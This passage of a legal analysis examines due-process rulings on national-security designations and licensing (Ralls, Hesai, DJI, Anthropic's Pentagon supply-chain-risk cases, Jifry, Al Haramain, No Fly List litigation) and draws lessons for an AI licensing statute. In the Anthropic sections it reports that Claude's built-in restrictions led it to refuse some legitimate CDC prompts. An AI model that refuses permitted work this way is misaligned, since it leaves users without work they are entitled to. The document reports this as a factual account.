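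The argument about sources justifies withholding classified documents, and the court accepted it for those, but it is much weaker for documents the government chose not to classify. If notice would be dangerous, an agency can try to show a particularized need for delay, or it can halt the activity first, as CFIUS did when it stopped construction. The judges in 2010 wrote that time constraints "cannot override constitutional constraints". Congress could avoid much of the difficulty by writing an AI statute that gives the agency enough time to prepare an unclassified file.

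### What Ralls got

In November 2014 the district court ordered CFIUS to give Ralls the unclassified material, according to the law-firm note *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls*. The committee had to list any documents it withheld as privileged, with its reasons, so that Ralls could contest them. Ralls could then reply in writing, and CFIUS would reconsider its recommendation. The President's order stayed in force in the meantime. The judge also refused to let Ralls sell the companies, noting that Ralls wanted to sell assets worth $6 million for $50,000.

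CFIUS produced 3,487 pages on November 21 and claimed privilege over parts of just two documents. A Mayer Brown note carried by Mondaq called this surprisingly forthcoming, but reported that the demand for divestment had not changed. The page count does not show whether Ralls learned anything useful, because such a file may consist largely of the company's own papers and public information. The note on the district court's order had expressed doubt that unclassified material would give Ralls enough information to answer the government's concerns.

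The two sides settled in November 2015, but the full terms were not public. fDi Intelligence reported that Ralls still had to dispose of the wind farms but could choose the buyer. The government had previously objected to that buyer, according to China Daily's *China's Sany settles lawsuit against US government* (2015). Martin (2015) noted in *CFIUS* that Ralls also said it could use Sany turbines in its other American projects, so the government apparently did not object to the turbines everywhere.

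*Ralls and US Government Settle Only CFIUS Suit in History*, by the law firm Steptoe, suggests that the government wanted to avoid a ruling on whether CFIUS could issue orders without the President. If so, Ralls got its concession mainly because its lawsuit threatened the committee's powers, and the documents may have mattered little.

### Limits of the rule for an AI developer

A company gains little from *Ralls* when the important evidence is classified. Suppose an agency refuses a license because of a model's score on the government's classified hacking benchmark, and the rest of the file is the developer's own safety reports and some published research. Under *Ralls*, the developer could read everything except the score, the tasks and the threshold.

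The court did not order CFIUS to write an unclassified summary of its classified evidence. A developer that wanted one would have to rely on Henderson's more general statement that knowing the factual basis for a decision is an essential part of due process. The agency would answer that she exempted classified information a few paragraphs later.

Because disclosure depends on classification, the rule also gives officials a reason to classify more documents or to base decisions on classified ones. In the 2010 case, the State Department agreed that it should redact only legitimately classified information. The court did not say how the People's Mojahedin could show that the department had redacted too much when it could not read the redacted passages.

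The rule does not guarantee a different result either. After the 2001 decision, the State Department let both Iranian groups respond, then designated the People's Mojahedin again within four months, and the court upheld the new designation. When *Ralls* came out, the law firm Paul Hastings predicted that the President would probably reach the same decision again and that the new decision would be safe from further review.

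A chance to respond may still help an AI developer more than it helped Ralls. CFIUS was predicting what the company's owners might do, and they could hardly disprove that prediction, but a developer may be able to show that a test was flawed.

Ralls already owned what the President ordered it to give up. Wakeman (2014), in *Bringing More Due Process to CFIUS*, called this a key fact and noted that CFIUS could change its regulations to require review before a deal closes. An AI licensing statute would require review before release from the start. A first-time applicant could argue that it already owns the model and has contracts with customers, much as Ralls had contracts with a utility. The government would reply that the developer still owns the model and never had a right to release it without a license. That reply is strong if the statute was in force before the developer built the model,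 but weak if the model was already on sale, as Mythos 5 was.

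## Hesai and Anthropic: the 2026 rulings on notice before a decision

Under *Ralls*, a company has the right to see the unclassified evidence and answer it before the government takes its property. In August and September 2026, courts had to decide when national security lets an agency act before hearing from the company. On August 18, the D.C. Circuit ruled that the Pentagon should have shown the Chinese sensor maker Hesai its evidence before blacklisting the company. On August 27, a federal court in California ruled that the Pentagon should have heard from Anthropic before labeling it a supply chain risk. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld a second supply chain risk label on Anthropic, although the Pentagon had heard from the company only after applying it.

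### The Pentagon's list and "stigma-plus"

Section 1260H of the defense authorization act for 2021 requires the Secretary of Defense to publish an annual list of "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. The Defense and Homeland Security departments may not sign contracts with a listed company, and the Energy Department may not give it grants or loans. The section does not require the Secretary to warn a company or hear from it before listing it.

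Hesai makes laser sensors that map a vehicle's surroundings, mainly for driver assistance and self-driving fleets. The Secretary listed the company in January 2024, and Hesai sued in May. In October, while the case was pending, he withdrew the listing and immediately relisted Hesai on additional grounds. He did not show Hesai the evidence before either listing.

The D.C. Circuit first had to find a protected interest. *Paul v. Davis* requires harm to reputation plus the loss of a legal right or status, a combination lawyers call "stigma-plus". In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) explained that a company can prove the "plus" by showing either that the government has formally or automatically excluded it from some category of government contracts, or that the stigma is bad enough to keep it broadly out of its chosen business.

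Hesai relied on automatic exclusion, an argument that goes back to *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), in which a police chief posted notices in a town's liquor stores forbidding the sale of alcohol to a named woman. The notices shamed her and took away a right her neighbors still had. Hesai had likewise lost the right to compete for federal contracts on the same terms as everyone else.

The government objected that Hesai had not named any contract it wanted. Garcia replied that the disqualification itself was the injury, and that the Supreme Court had not asked whether the woman in *Constantineau* planned to buy alcohol. He did not decide what would happen if a company had disavowed any interest in federal work, or if such work were so remote from its business that the exclusion was only theoretical.

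If an AI agency publicly found a model too dangerous to release, it would damage the developer's reputation, but the developer would still need to show the "plus", a change in its legal status. If Congress barred developers that were refused a license from federal contracts, *Hesai* would apply almost directly. Otherwise the developer would have to argue that the refusal itself changed its legal status, which is easier for a license holder than for a first-time applicant.

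### Why the evidence had to come first

Garcia applied the rule from the Iranian opposition cases and *Ralls*. Once the Secretary had tentatively decided to list Hesai, he had to tell the company, disclose the unclassified material he meant to rely on, and let the company reply at least in writing. The court was now applying the rule to a procurement blacklist, under a statute that does not mention notice.

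The Secretary argued that a hearing could wait because the list served national security. Garcia answered, as Judge Sentelle had answered the State Department in 2001, that the government can delay notice only if it makes a "particularized" showing that earlier notice would harm security or foreign policy.

Two older cases illustrate what might justify government action without advance notice. In *Palestine Information Office v. Shultz* (1988), the D.C. Circuit let the government close a foreign mission without an advance hearing because international relations were volatile and required prompt action. In *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing Co.* (1974), the Supreme Court allowed officials to seize a yacht without warning, partly because someone could have moved, hidden or destroyed it.

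The Secretary suggested a more specific danger, that a company that knew a listing was coming might spin off assets or conceal who owned it. But he did not explain why Hesai would do so. Hesai was publicly traded, and it already knew of the Pentagon's interest because it had been on the list since January. The government could not meet the test by describing what companies in general might do.

Under *Hesai*, an AI agency that withheld notice because it feared a developer would publish its model's weights would need evidence about that developer, such as a threat to publish or a history of releasing weights against officials' advice. The yacht case helps the agency somewhat, since nobody can recall weights once they are public. A developer that has kept its weights secret for years for commercial reasons would have a good argument that this fear is unfounded.

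### Why the error was not harmless

The district court had ruled for the Secretary because Hesai had not shown that notice would have changed anything. This is the usual harmless-error argument, that a court should excuse a procedural mistake that did not affect the outcome. On appeal, the Secretary pointed out that Hesai had not identified the additional evidence it would have submitted.

Garcia wrote that when an agency completely fails to follow a required procedure, the failure is not harmless if there is any uncertainty about its effect. Hesai had lost the chance to submit evidence and to tailor its arguments to the Secretary's. Knowing the reasons for the January listing was not enough, because the October decision added new reasons and evidence.

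The court sent the matter back to the Secretary but left the 2024 listing in place while he corrected the procedure. By then he had put Hesai on the June 2026 list and published his reasons, as a 2024 amendment required. An AI developer that won on the same ground might also remain without a license while the agency reconsidered.

### DJI and the redacted explanation

Four days before *Hesai*, the drone maker DJI lost a due process challenge to the same list in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*. Garcia (2026), who wrote both opinions, explained that DJI had mentioned that it could not contract with the Defense Department but had not argued that this exclusion created a protected interest. It argued only that the listing broadly kept it out of its business. That claim failed because DJI still led the market, with about 90 percent of global consumer sales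 according to testimony the court cited. The court contrasted DJI with a dairy company that had sold almost everything it made to the government and could not survive a finding that it lacked integrity.

The outcomes therefore differed because the companies made different arguments. The court did not hold that DJI deserved less notice than Hesai. If a large AI developer with several products on sale relied on the broader theory, it would probably fail for the same reason as DJI, but a start-up with one model might succeed.

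DJI did win on a point about secret reasons. The Secretary's report contained a section headed "DJI Contributes to the Chinese Defense Industrial Base", and he had redacted every word below the heading. The district court upheld the finding without reading the classified text, relying on other parts of the report and arguments in the government's brief. Garcia held that this violated the *Chenery* principle, from a 1947 Supreme Court case, that a court may uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave. The redacted explanation might have been unrelated to the facts that the government's lawyers later emphasized. He returned the case for the district court to examine the classified record and decide whether DJI or its lawyers should get some access to it.

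This part of the ruling is useful to AI developers because it comes from administrative law, so they would not have to show a protected interest. If an agency classified its explanation of why a model failed, its lawyers could not defend the refusal by citing public research on what similar models can do. A judge would have to read the classified explanation itself. This argument would be much harder to make in export control, which Congress exempted from the usual judicial review.

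DJI also complained that the Secretary had not listed Nokia Bell, Volkswagen and Nissan, which DJI considered similar. The court rejected this because an agency must explain departures from its own earlier positions but need not investigate every comparable company before acting. A licensing agency would accumulate earlier positions as it ruled on one model after another. A refused developer could then point to a rival's approval, if it could find out what the agency had approved and why.

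### Anthropic's two designations

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, began over a contract. Since March 2025 the department had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". At a meeting on February 24 he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept this, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

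Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred defense contractors from doing business with the company.

The formal decisions followed on March 3 under two procurement laws. One, 10 U.S.C. 3252, applies to defense procurement. The other, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and lets an agency head exclude a supplier that poses a risk to the agency's information technology. Anthropic received notice on March 4. On March 6, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

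On March 9 Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation in California and the section 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit, where Congress directs such challenges. The Pentagon gave Anthropic the supporting documents on March 19. The docket reproduced in the Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that the government's response to Anthropic's emergency motion in the D.C. Circuit was due the same day.

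The main document was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael cited Anthropic's refusal to allow all lawful uses and its ability to alter Claude's safeguards and weights. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad, and that the questions had made him doubt whether the software would keep working when the military needed it. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. According to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of the later ruling by the AI news site Bot Mutiny, press reports in the record connected the episode to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

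The Pentagon's procurement exclusion was a choice of supplier, and a customer normally has more freedom to refuse a product than a regulator has to deny a license and so forbid its sale to everyone. But officials making either decision predict how an AI model will behave, and they can get the technical facts wrong.

### The California ruling

The California court granted Anthropic summary judgment, a decision without trial, on nearly all its claims. It held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, violated section 3252 and acted arbitrarily. On due process, it found that Anthropic had a protected liberty interest and faced a serious risk of an erroneous decision, and that the government had shown no urgency that justified skipping a hearing.

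The risk of error was real. The Pentagon's assessment depended mainly on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude after it was installed in a national security system, and so could interfere with the deployed model. By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from that claim, and nobody disputed that Anthropic had no such access. Anthropic also could not directly see how the department used the model, and its usage restrictions were contract terms that it had no technical means to enforce. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model.

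Anthropic could have corrected the mistake in a short letter if the Pentagon had shown it the claim in February. Mistakes like this make disclosure valuable under *Mathews*. Disclosure would have helped less with the remaining reason, that officials did not trust a company that criticized them in the press.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also described events that are hard to reconcile with an emergency:

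- The department had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, with the disputed restrictions already in place.
- Its record identified no supply chain risk from the company before March 2.
- Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" on February 24.
- Officials kept negotiating after the designation and told Anthropic that the two sides were very close to a deal.
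- Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

Secrecy was not much of an obstacle to giving notice either. The court was able to discuss Michael's memorandum and his emails with Amodei in a public order in August, so it is difficult to see why the company could not have read the reasons in February.

Hegseth and the department conceded that they had made procedural errors under the statute. The court found that those errors were not harmless.

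### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

A month later, the D.C. Circuit denied Anthropic's petitions by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049, with Judge Katsas writing for himself and Judge Rao. In April the panel had refused to suspend the exclusion while the case went on, weighing the financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtained AI "during an active military conflict". It also called the question of what counts as an urgent national security interest novel and difficult, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

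Section 4713, unlike section 1260H, has its own notice rules. The agency head must normally notify the supplier and let it respond before deciding. The agency head may "temporarily delay" notice if he or she determines that an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, but must give notice as soon as practicable after dealing with the urgent problem.

The majority rejected Anthropic's due process claim because the department had promptly told the company of the exclusion and its reasons, then given it a fair opportunity to object. Bot Mutiny reports that the opinion allowed both the notice and the opportunity to object to come after the exclusion because the department needed to move quickly.

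Anthropic also argued that the department faced no real urgency and had therefore broken the statute's notice rule. The majority held that any such error was harmless. Anthropic had received the supporting material on March 19 and replied, and on June 3 Hegseth refused to reconsider. Because Anthropic had "already mounted a failed challenge", the majority reasoned, it could not show that an earlier opportunity would have helped.

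Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. Katsas held that this requires no bad motive; it was enough that Anthropic deliberately builds restrictions into Claude. The lack of a back door did not help the company, because Anthropic trains every new version and the department could not keep using old ones forever. The correction that had mattered in the California case therefore did not affect the Washington ruling.

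In its later request for rehearing, Anthropic said the government had switched from arguing that the company could interfere with a deployed model to arguing that it could modify each new version before deployment. If the new argument was missing from the March documents, Anthropic could not have answered it in its first reply. Its position would then resemble that of Hesai, which knew the reasons for its original listing but not those added in October.

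The majority also relied on occasions when Claude's restrictions had kept it from doing tasks for government users. In one such incident, described by the California court, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the general commercial version. Anthropic worked with the CDC to fix this, and nothing in the record suggested malice or even negligence. An agency that read only a log of refusals might well miss that explanation.

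Judge Henderson, who wrote *Ralls*, dissented. Bot Mutiny reports that she read "manipulate" in light of neighboring words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it covers only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. It would not cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same designation. On her reading, the department had no power to exclude Anthropic on these facts, whatever procedure it used.

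### Whether the rulings can be reconciled

*Hesai* and the D.C. Circuit's Anthropic ruling fit reasonably well as a rule and an exception. An agency must normally give notice before it decides, but it may give notice afterward if it has a real need to act quickly. The Pentagon could have listed Hesai a month later without affecting any military operation. Claude, however, was already running on the department's systems during a conflict, and officials said they feared it might fail them. If they honestly believed this, they had a stronger reason to hurry than they would when updating an annual list.

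The evidence of urgency is much less convincing. *Hesai* requires a particularized showing, and according to Anthropic's rehearing petition, Hegseth asserted urgency in a single conclusory sentence. The two sides had been arguing over the contract since the fall, and Hegseth set the February deadline himself. The 180 days allowed for removal also suggest the danger was tolerable for a while. The government can fairly reply that an agency may need to stop further reliance on a product immediately even if removing it takes months. That would justify a short comment period, perhaps the three days between the February 24 meeting and the deadline, but it does not explain why the department kept its evidence from Anthropic during that time.

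The ultimatum was not adequate notice either. It identified the disputed contract term and the consequences if Anthropic refused, but it did not disclose the claim about backdoor access. According to the California court, Hegseth did not say at the meeting that Claude was unsafe or insecure. The D.C. Circuit had found Ralls's exchanges with CFIUS insufficient for much the same reason.

The later hearing is another difference between the cases. Anthropic got the Pentagon's documents after 15 days, replied, and received a decision on its objections. But the majority's reasoning on harmless error is hard to reconcile with *Hesai*, in which the court refused to presume that an earlier hearing would have changed nothing. In Anthropic's case, the majority treated the failure of the later hearing as proof that an earlier one would not have helped. By the time of that later hearing, Hegseth had publicly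 announced his decision and the President had ordered every agency to stop using Claude. An official in that position has much more to lose by changing his mind than one who has not yet decided.

Read broadly, the majority's approach would let an agency skip notice, reject the company's objections afterward, and cite that rejection as proof that the lack of notice did no harm. The decision can also be read more narrowly, because the majority found harmless error only for the statutory notice claim and rejected the constitutional claim on the ground that urgency made later notice sufficient. On that reading, *Hesai* still governs cases in which the agency has violated the Constitution. A developer denied a license should argue for the narrower reading.

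The different statutes explain why Anthropic won one statutory argument and lost the other. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under section 3252, which has a narrower definition of supply chain risk. But both courts applied the same Fifth Amendment, and the scale of the government's action may account for part of their difference on due process. The California court was also reviewing the ban across all agencies and Hegseth's order that contractors end even nonmilitary business with Anthropic, and under *Mathews* a greater loss calls for more procedure. But the same officials acted within days for much the same reasons, and it is hard to see how both courts could be right about whether there was time to hear Anthropic first.

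An AI agency revoking a deployed model's license would cite the D.C. Circuit's Anthropic ruling. The ruling would help the agency less in refusing a model's first license, because an unreleased model is not yet in anyone's systems.

### The appeals

On October 13 Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that circuit precedent requires notice before a national security designation unless the government shows a particularized need for delay. It also complains that an American company with a history of government work has received "less procedural protection than purported foreign terrorist organizations", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The comparison is fair on timing, because the Iranian groups did win a right to advance notice, but those groups were not supplying software to the military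 during a conflict.

Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The petition appeared to be undecided on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* Morse based the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, but the tension with *Hesai* gives the judges another reason to take this one.

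In the California case, an appeal of the March injunction had already reached the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, as No. 26-2011, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). WIRED expected years of appeals over both the August and the September rulings. A Ninth Circuit decision would not bind the D.C. Circuit, so the Supreme Court might need to settle a lasting disagreement about urgency.

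### Classified records under section 1327

A supplier can challenge a section 4713 exclusion under 41 U.S.C. 1327, which gives it 60 days after notification to petition the D.C. Circuit and bars other judicial review. The government files the administrative record with the court. The supplier receives the unclassified part, except for privileged or otherwise protected material, with safeguards for trade secrets. Classified information goes only to the judges, who review it ex parte and in camera.

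This is stricter than the rule for the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Under Section 1260H, the government "may" submit classified information to the court in that way, and in DJI's case Garcia left the district court free to consider some form of access for the company or its lawyers. Section 1327 leaves much less room for this. If Congress copied Section 1327 into an AI licensing law, a developer denied a license because of its result on a classified benchmark could get a court to review that result but could not read it. Anthropic's case was a poor test of that procedure, because the Pentagon's main document was a memorandum that the company eventually received.

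## Jifry and Al Haramain: decisions that rest on classified evidence

*Ralls* and *Hesai* help a company answer evidence the government could have disclosed, but they help much less when the decisive evidence is classified. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), the D.C. Circuit let the government revoke two pilots' licenses based on intelligence reports the pilots never saw. In *Al Haramain v. Treasury* (2012), the Ninth Circuit also allowed classified evidence but required the agency to consider writing a summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance read the file.

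### Two pilots and a classified file

Tarek Jifry and Maan Zarie, both Saudi citizens, piloted aircraft outside the United States on certificates from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In August 2002 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) told the FAA that the two men were a security risk, citing only "information available to us". The FAA moved to revoke their certificates, and they appealed to the National Transportation Safety Board. The appeal at first proceeded much like an ordinary case, and in January 2003 an administrative law judge ordered the agencies to list the documents they were withholding and make key witnesses available for questioning.

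A week later the FAA dropped the case, and the FAA and TSA issued new rules without public comment. Under these rules, the FAA automatically suspends any pilot the TSA finds to be a security threat, which includes people only suspected of being one. A foreign pilot living abroad may request any releasable material and reply in writing. The TSA's deputy administrator then reviews the whole file afresh.

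The TSA served new notices on both men the same day. An official wrote that he had reviewed the available materials and determined that "you pose a security threat". The TSA then released documents that left out the factual basis for this finding, which was classified. The pilots swore they were no threat and said they could not rebut allegations they did not know. The deputy administrator ruled against them, and the safety board reviewed only whether the TSA had notified them properly.

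The D.C. Circuit upheld the revocations in *Tarek H. Jifry and Maan H. Zarie v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2004), in an opinion by Judge Rogers. The three judges read the intelligence reports ex parte and in camera, looking for evidence that a reasonable person might accept as enough. Rogers wrote that the record was "not lengthy" and that the basis for the TSA's conclusion was "obvious". The pilots had asked for an index of the withheld documents, but she wrote that the judges could see for themselves whether the reports were properly classified. She also held that courts have inherent authority to read classified material this way, without a statute permitting it.

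After the oral argument, the pilots sent the court new information. Rogers declined to consider it because the court could review only what the TSA had when it made its decision, and the pilots had known the information since 2001. She noted that the pilots could still send it to the TSA. But people who don't know what they are accused of can hardly tell which facts about themselves to submit, or when.

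On due process, Rogers applied *Mathews* balancing and found that the pilots' interest in flying foreign aircraft abroad "pales in significance" beside the government's interest in keeping terrorists out of cockpits. She addressed the risk of error briefly, noting that, whatever the risk, the pilots could reply in writing, a senior official reviewed the file afresh, and judges then read it.

She relied on the terrorist designation cases, in which the court had required disclosure of only the unclassified evidence. *Jifry* went further than those cases, because their unclassified evidence had been enough to support the designations, while the pilots' unclassified file contained no facts about them. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit said it was an open question whether a terrorist designation could depend on secret evidence, but it had already allowed this for pilots' licenses. The Supreme Court declined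 to hear the pilots' case in 2005, according to a *Response to Motion for Reconsideration* (2005) from another lawsuit.

### How much the pilots' nationality mattered

Foreigners outside the United States generally have no due process rights unless they have substantial connections to the country. Rogers assumed that Jifry and Zarie had due process rights, without deciding whether they had such connections, and held that they had received all the process they were due.

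The pilots' circumstances still affected the balance, because they lost only the ability to use American certificates abroad. Jifry had not flown his airline's route to the United States for nine years, and Zarie had not done so for four. An American developer that could not sell its main product at home would have a much stronger interest. In a court filing, the privacy group EPIC similarly tried to limit *Jifry* by pointing out that it concerned nonresident foreign pilots.

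That argument is now much weaker. In 2023, the D.C. Circuit cited *Jifry* in *Busic v. TSA*, a case about the No Fly List, and found that the balance was "decisively in the TSA's favor". In April 2026, the court followed *Jifry* again in a case brought by an American citizen, Saad bin Khalid.

### The hearing Congress gave to citizens

The TSA had already issued a separate rule for American pilots, *Threat Assessments Regarding Citizens of the United States* (2003). In December 2003 Congress enacted section 46111 of *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, which gives them a fuller hearing. The FAA must still act against a certificate when the TSA reports a threat or a suspected threat, and must do so immediately if the TSA asks. But a citizen can have a hearing on the record before an administrative law judge, who is not bound by either agency's findings.

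If the order rests on classified information, the judge must have a security clearance and reviews the information ex parte and in camera. The TSA "shall provide" an unclassified summary if the pilot asks for one, but another paragraph requires the TSA to write procedures under which it "may" provide summaries. The better reading is that the pilot has a right to a summary and the procedures govern how the TSA prepares it, although they might allow a summary with very little detail.

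The next appeal goes to a panel whose members have security clearances, do not work for the TSA and can see every relevant document. A pilot who appeals must receive a written explanation and the supporting documents, as far as national security and other laws permit. Either the pilot or the TSA can then go to a federal appeals court.

This would be considerably better for an AI developer than the review in *Jifry*. The court there decided only that a reasonable official could think Jifry and Zarie were dangerous, and nobody outside the TSA ever decided whether they were. Under section 46111, an independent judge can read the same file as the agency and reach a different conclusion.

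The section has gaps as a model for an AI statute. It does not provide for cleared counsel, so the judge still hears only one side's account of the secret evidence. It also covers only an "individual who is a citizen", so Congress would have to extend the right to companies and decide how to treat American developers with foreign owners.

### The Oregon charity

The Al Haramain Islamic Foundation of Oregon ran a prayer house in Ashland and distributed religious books. It shared a name and several leaders with a much larger Saudi charity. In February 2004 the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers sanctions, froze the Oregon foundation's assets while investigating whether it supported terrorism.

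OFAC gave no reasons. The one item it specifically requested was a copy of a Koran the charity had distributed, so the charity guessed, wrongly, that OFAC was concerned about its distribution of Korans. The charity also guessed, correctly, that OFAC was interested in more than $150,000 it had sent to the Saudi charity for what it described as humanitarian relief in Chechnya. In September OFAC designated the charity as a terrorist organization and mentioned the Chechen money in a press release. The charity asked for reconsideration in 2005, got no answer and sued in 2007. OFAC renewed the designation in 2008 for three reasons but had given the charity notice of only one.

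In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. United States Department of the Treasury* (2012), Judge Graber rejected the charity's broadest argument, that OFAC could not use classified evidence without disclosing it. Under that rule, an agency with a classified report that an organization funded terrorists would have to show the organization the report or take no action against it. Every federal court that had considered the argument had rejected it.

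The Ninth Circuit's own decision in *American-Arab Anti-Discrimination Committee v. Reno* (1995) was an obstacle. That case was about excluding long-time residents from the country, and the court had called the use of undisclosed classified evidence presumptively unconstitutional. Graber doubted that the decision was still good law, but she did not need to overrule it. She held that fighting terrorism during a declared national emergency was extraordinary enough to overcome the presumption. The undisclosed evidence in the 1995 case had also contained nothing about what the residents themselves had done.

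The charity did better with a narrower argument, that OFAC should have tried to reduce the unfairness of relying on classified evidence. Graber agreed that a party that does not know the charge may be unable to correct even a simple mistake. OFAC could have provided an unclassified summary, which by definition reveals no classified information, or shown the evidence to a lawyer with a security clearance, whom the government already trusts. OFAC did not claim that either measure would have harmed national security in this case, but argued that such measures would overwhelm it because it had designated so many people. Graber was not persuaded, since few of those people were American, few responded at all, and OFAC had managed to write a three-page summary for another charity. She held that OFAC's failure to pursue these measures violated due process.

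An agency has to consider providing a summary or letting cleared counsel see the evidence, but it does not always have to do either. Sometimes a summary is impossible because the subject itself is classified. The government may also have good reason to keep material even from a cleared lawyer, and Graber cited an earlier case in which disclosure to a few lawyers had led to a leak of military secrets. She told agencies and courts to consider how much of the evidence was classified, how serious the threat was, and what would help the accused party respond.

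This duty suits a classified hacking benchmark quite well, because the developer already knows the subject and the agency can describe the result without releasing the tasks. Intelligence that a foreign service had stolen the model's weights would be harder to summarize, because even the date of the theft might identify the source.

A designation stops an American organization from doing any business, so a court might require less of an agency that only refuses to license one model.

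### Why the charity still lost

Graber found the violations harmless. She required the charity to show that, with proper procedure, it could have changed the outcome and plausibly would have. The charity had known about the Chechen donation but had failed to satisfy OFAC about it, and it could do little about its historical ties to the Saudi charity. After reading the classified record, the judges were confident that better access would have made no difference. The charity won a separate claim that OFAC needed a warrant to seize its assets.

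The charity had almost no way to meet this burden on the classified evidence, because it had to explain how it would have answered documents it had never seen. The judges who assessed that explanation had read only the government's account. With a summary of the evidence or a lawyer cleared to read it, the charity might have exposed errors in that account, so the judges' confidence in it is weak evidence that the charity needed neither.

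The D.C. Circuit was more generous in *Hesai*, where uncertainty about the effect of the missing procedure was enough for the company to win. But *Hesai* concerned unclassified evidence, and Al Haramain had received some notice. A developer would want both the Ninth Circuit's duty to consider summaries and the D.C. Circuit's approach to harmless error, but it may not get to choose its court. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would send challenges to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which does not have to follow the Ninth Circuit.

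### Later rulings on the No Fly List

People on the No Fly List, whom the government suspects of being terrorist threats, cannot board commercial flights. Until 2015, travelers who complained received a letter that neither confirmed nor denied that they were on the list. A federal court in Oregon held in 2014 that this was unconstitutional. The government then began telling American travelers whether they were listed and giving those who were an unclassified summary of the reasons when it thought security allowed. It also told several of the plaintiffs that they were not on the list.

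Four American citizens who remained on the No Fly List continued the case. In *Kashem v. Barr*, Judge Fisher (2019) made the test from *Al Haramain* more definite. The government may withhold a reason or a piece of evidence only if it is classified and truly implicates national security, and only if the government cannot take reasonable measures, such as providing a summary or using cleared counsel, without unduly implicating national security. Fisher wrote that a court's review should be "thorough and critical". The court should make the government explain what it withheld, why, and why no less drastic measure would do.

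The four men lost anyway. Three had received fairly detailed summaries, two of which described alleged weapons training in Somalia. The fourth received one sentence, saying that the government had concerns about the nature and purpose of his travel to Yemen in 2010. The judges read the classified file and concluded that the government could not tell him more. They did not require access for lawyers with clearances, because the record did not show that any of the men had one. Fisher added that any error on this point was harmless, since the government had generally disclosed its reasons. That is hard to accept in the case of the man who had been to Yemen, because he did not know what he was accused of.

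A notice that discloses only the topic of the government's concern can still help someone who has a good explanation. In *Tarhuni v. Lynch* (2015), another Oregon case, the notice mentioned only concerns about a man's travel to Libya. He described in detail what he had done there, and the government took him off the No Fly List, partly because of his reply.

Khalid had less success. The government told him it was concerned about his association with a known terrorist organization, which it did not name. It also questioned his candor in a 2012 interview with the FBI, when he was 16 or 17. He denied any such association and said he had answered truthfully as far as he could remember. He suspected that the government was relying on his estranged mother, whom he called unreliable, but he could not confirm this.

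The D.C. Circuit rejected his challenge on April 14, 2026. According to Judge Pillard (2026) in *Saad Bin Khalid v. Transportation Security Administration*, officials gave detailed reasons for sealing law enforcement and aviation security material but made no specific representations about the classified part. The judges read that part themselves and decided the government had classified it properly. Under *Kashem*, the government would also have had to explain why it could not give Khalid a fuller summary or show the evidence to a cleared lawyer.

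Before judges rely on secret evidence, the D.C. Circuit requires the government to publicly disclose as much of it as it can without compromising the privilege it claims. But that disclosure comes in court, after the agency has decided.

The ruling's limit on judicial review could matter more for AI licenses. The court could review the TSA's order but not the work of the Threat Screening Center, the FBI-run body that assesses the intelligence and compiles the list. The TSA's findings had closely followed the center's recommendation, and Pillard thought it reasonable for the TSA to trust the more expert body. An AI licensing agency might adopt a classified finding by the NSA in the same way. A court would then ask whether the agency was reasonable to trust the NSA, and might never ask whether the NSA had tested the right version of the model. Congress could prevent this by making the NSA's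 test records part of the file that the court reviews.

### Whether Congress must authorize secret evidence

A developer could also argue that the agency had no authority to use secret evidence. The best support is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Greene v. McElroy* (1959). William Greene was an aeronautical engineer and the general manager of a company that made equipment for the Navy. In 1953 the Secretary of the Navy barred him from classified work because of his alleged Communist associations. The company had to dismiss him, and his income fell from $18,000 a year to about $4,400. At his hearings, officials questioned him from confidential reports he could not read, and even the hearing board's members did not know who the informants were.

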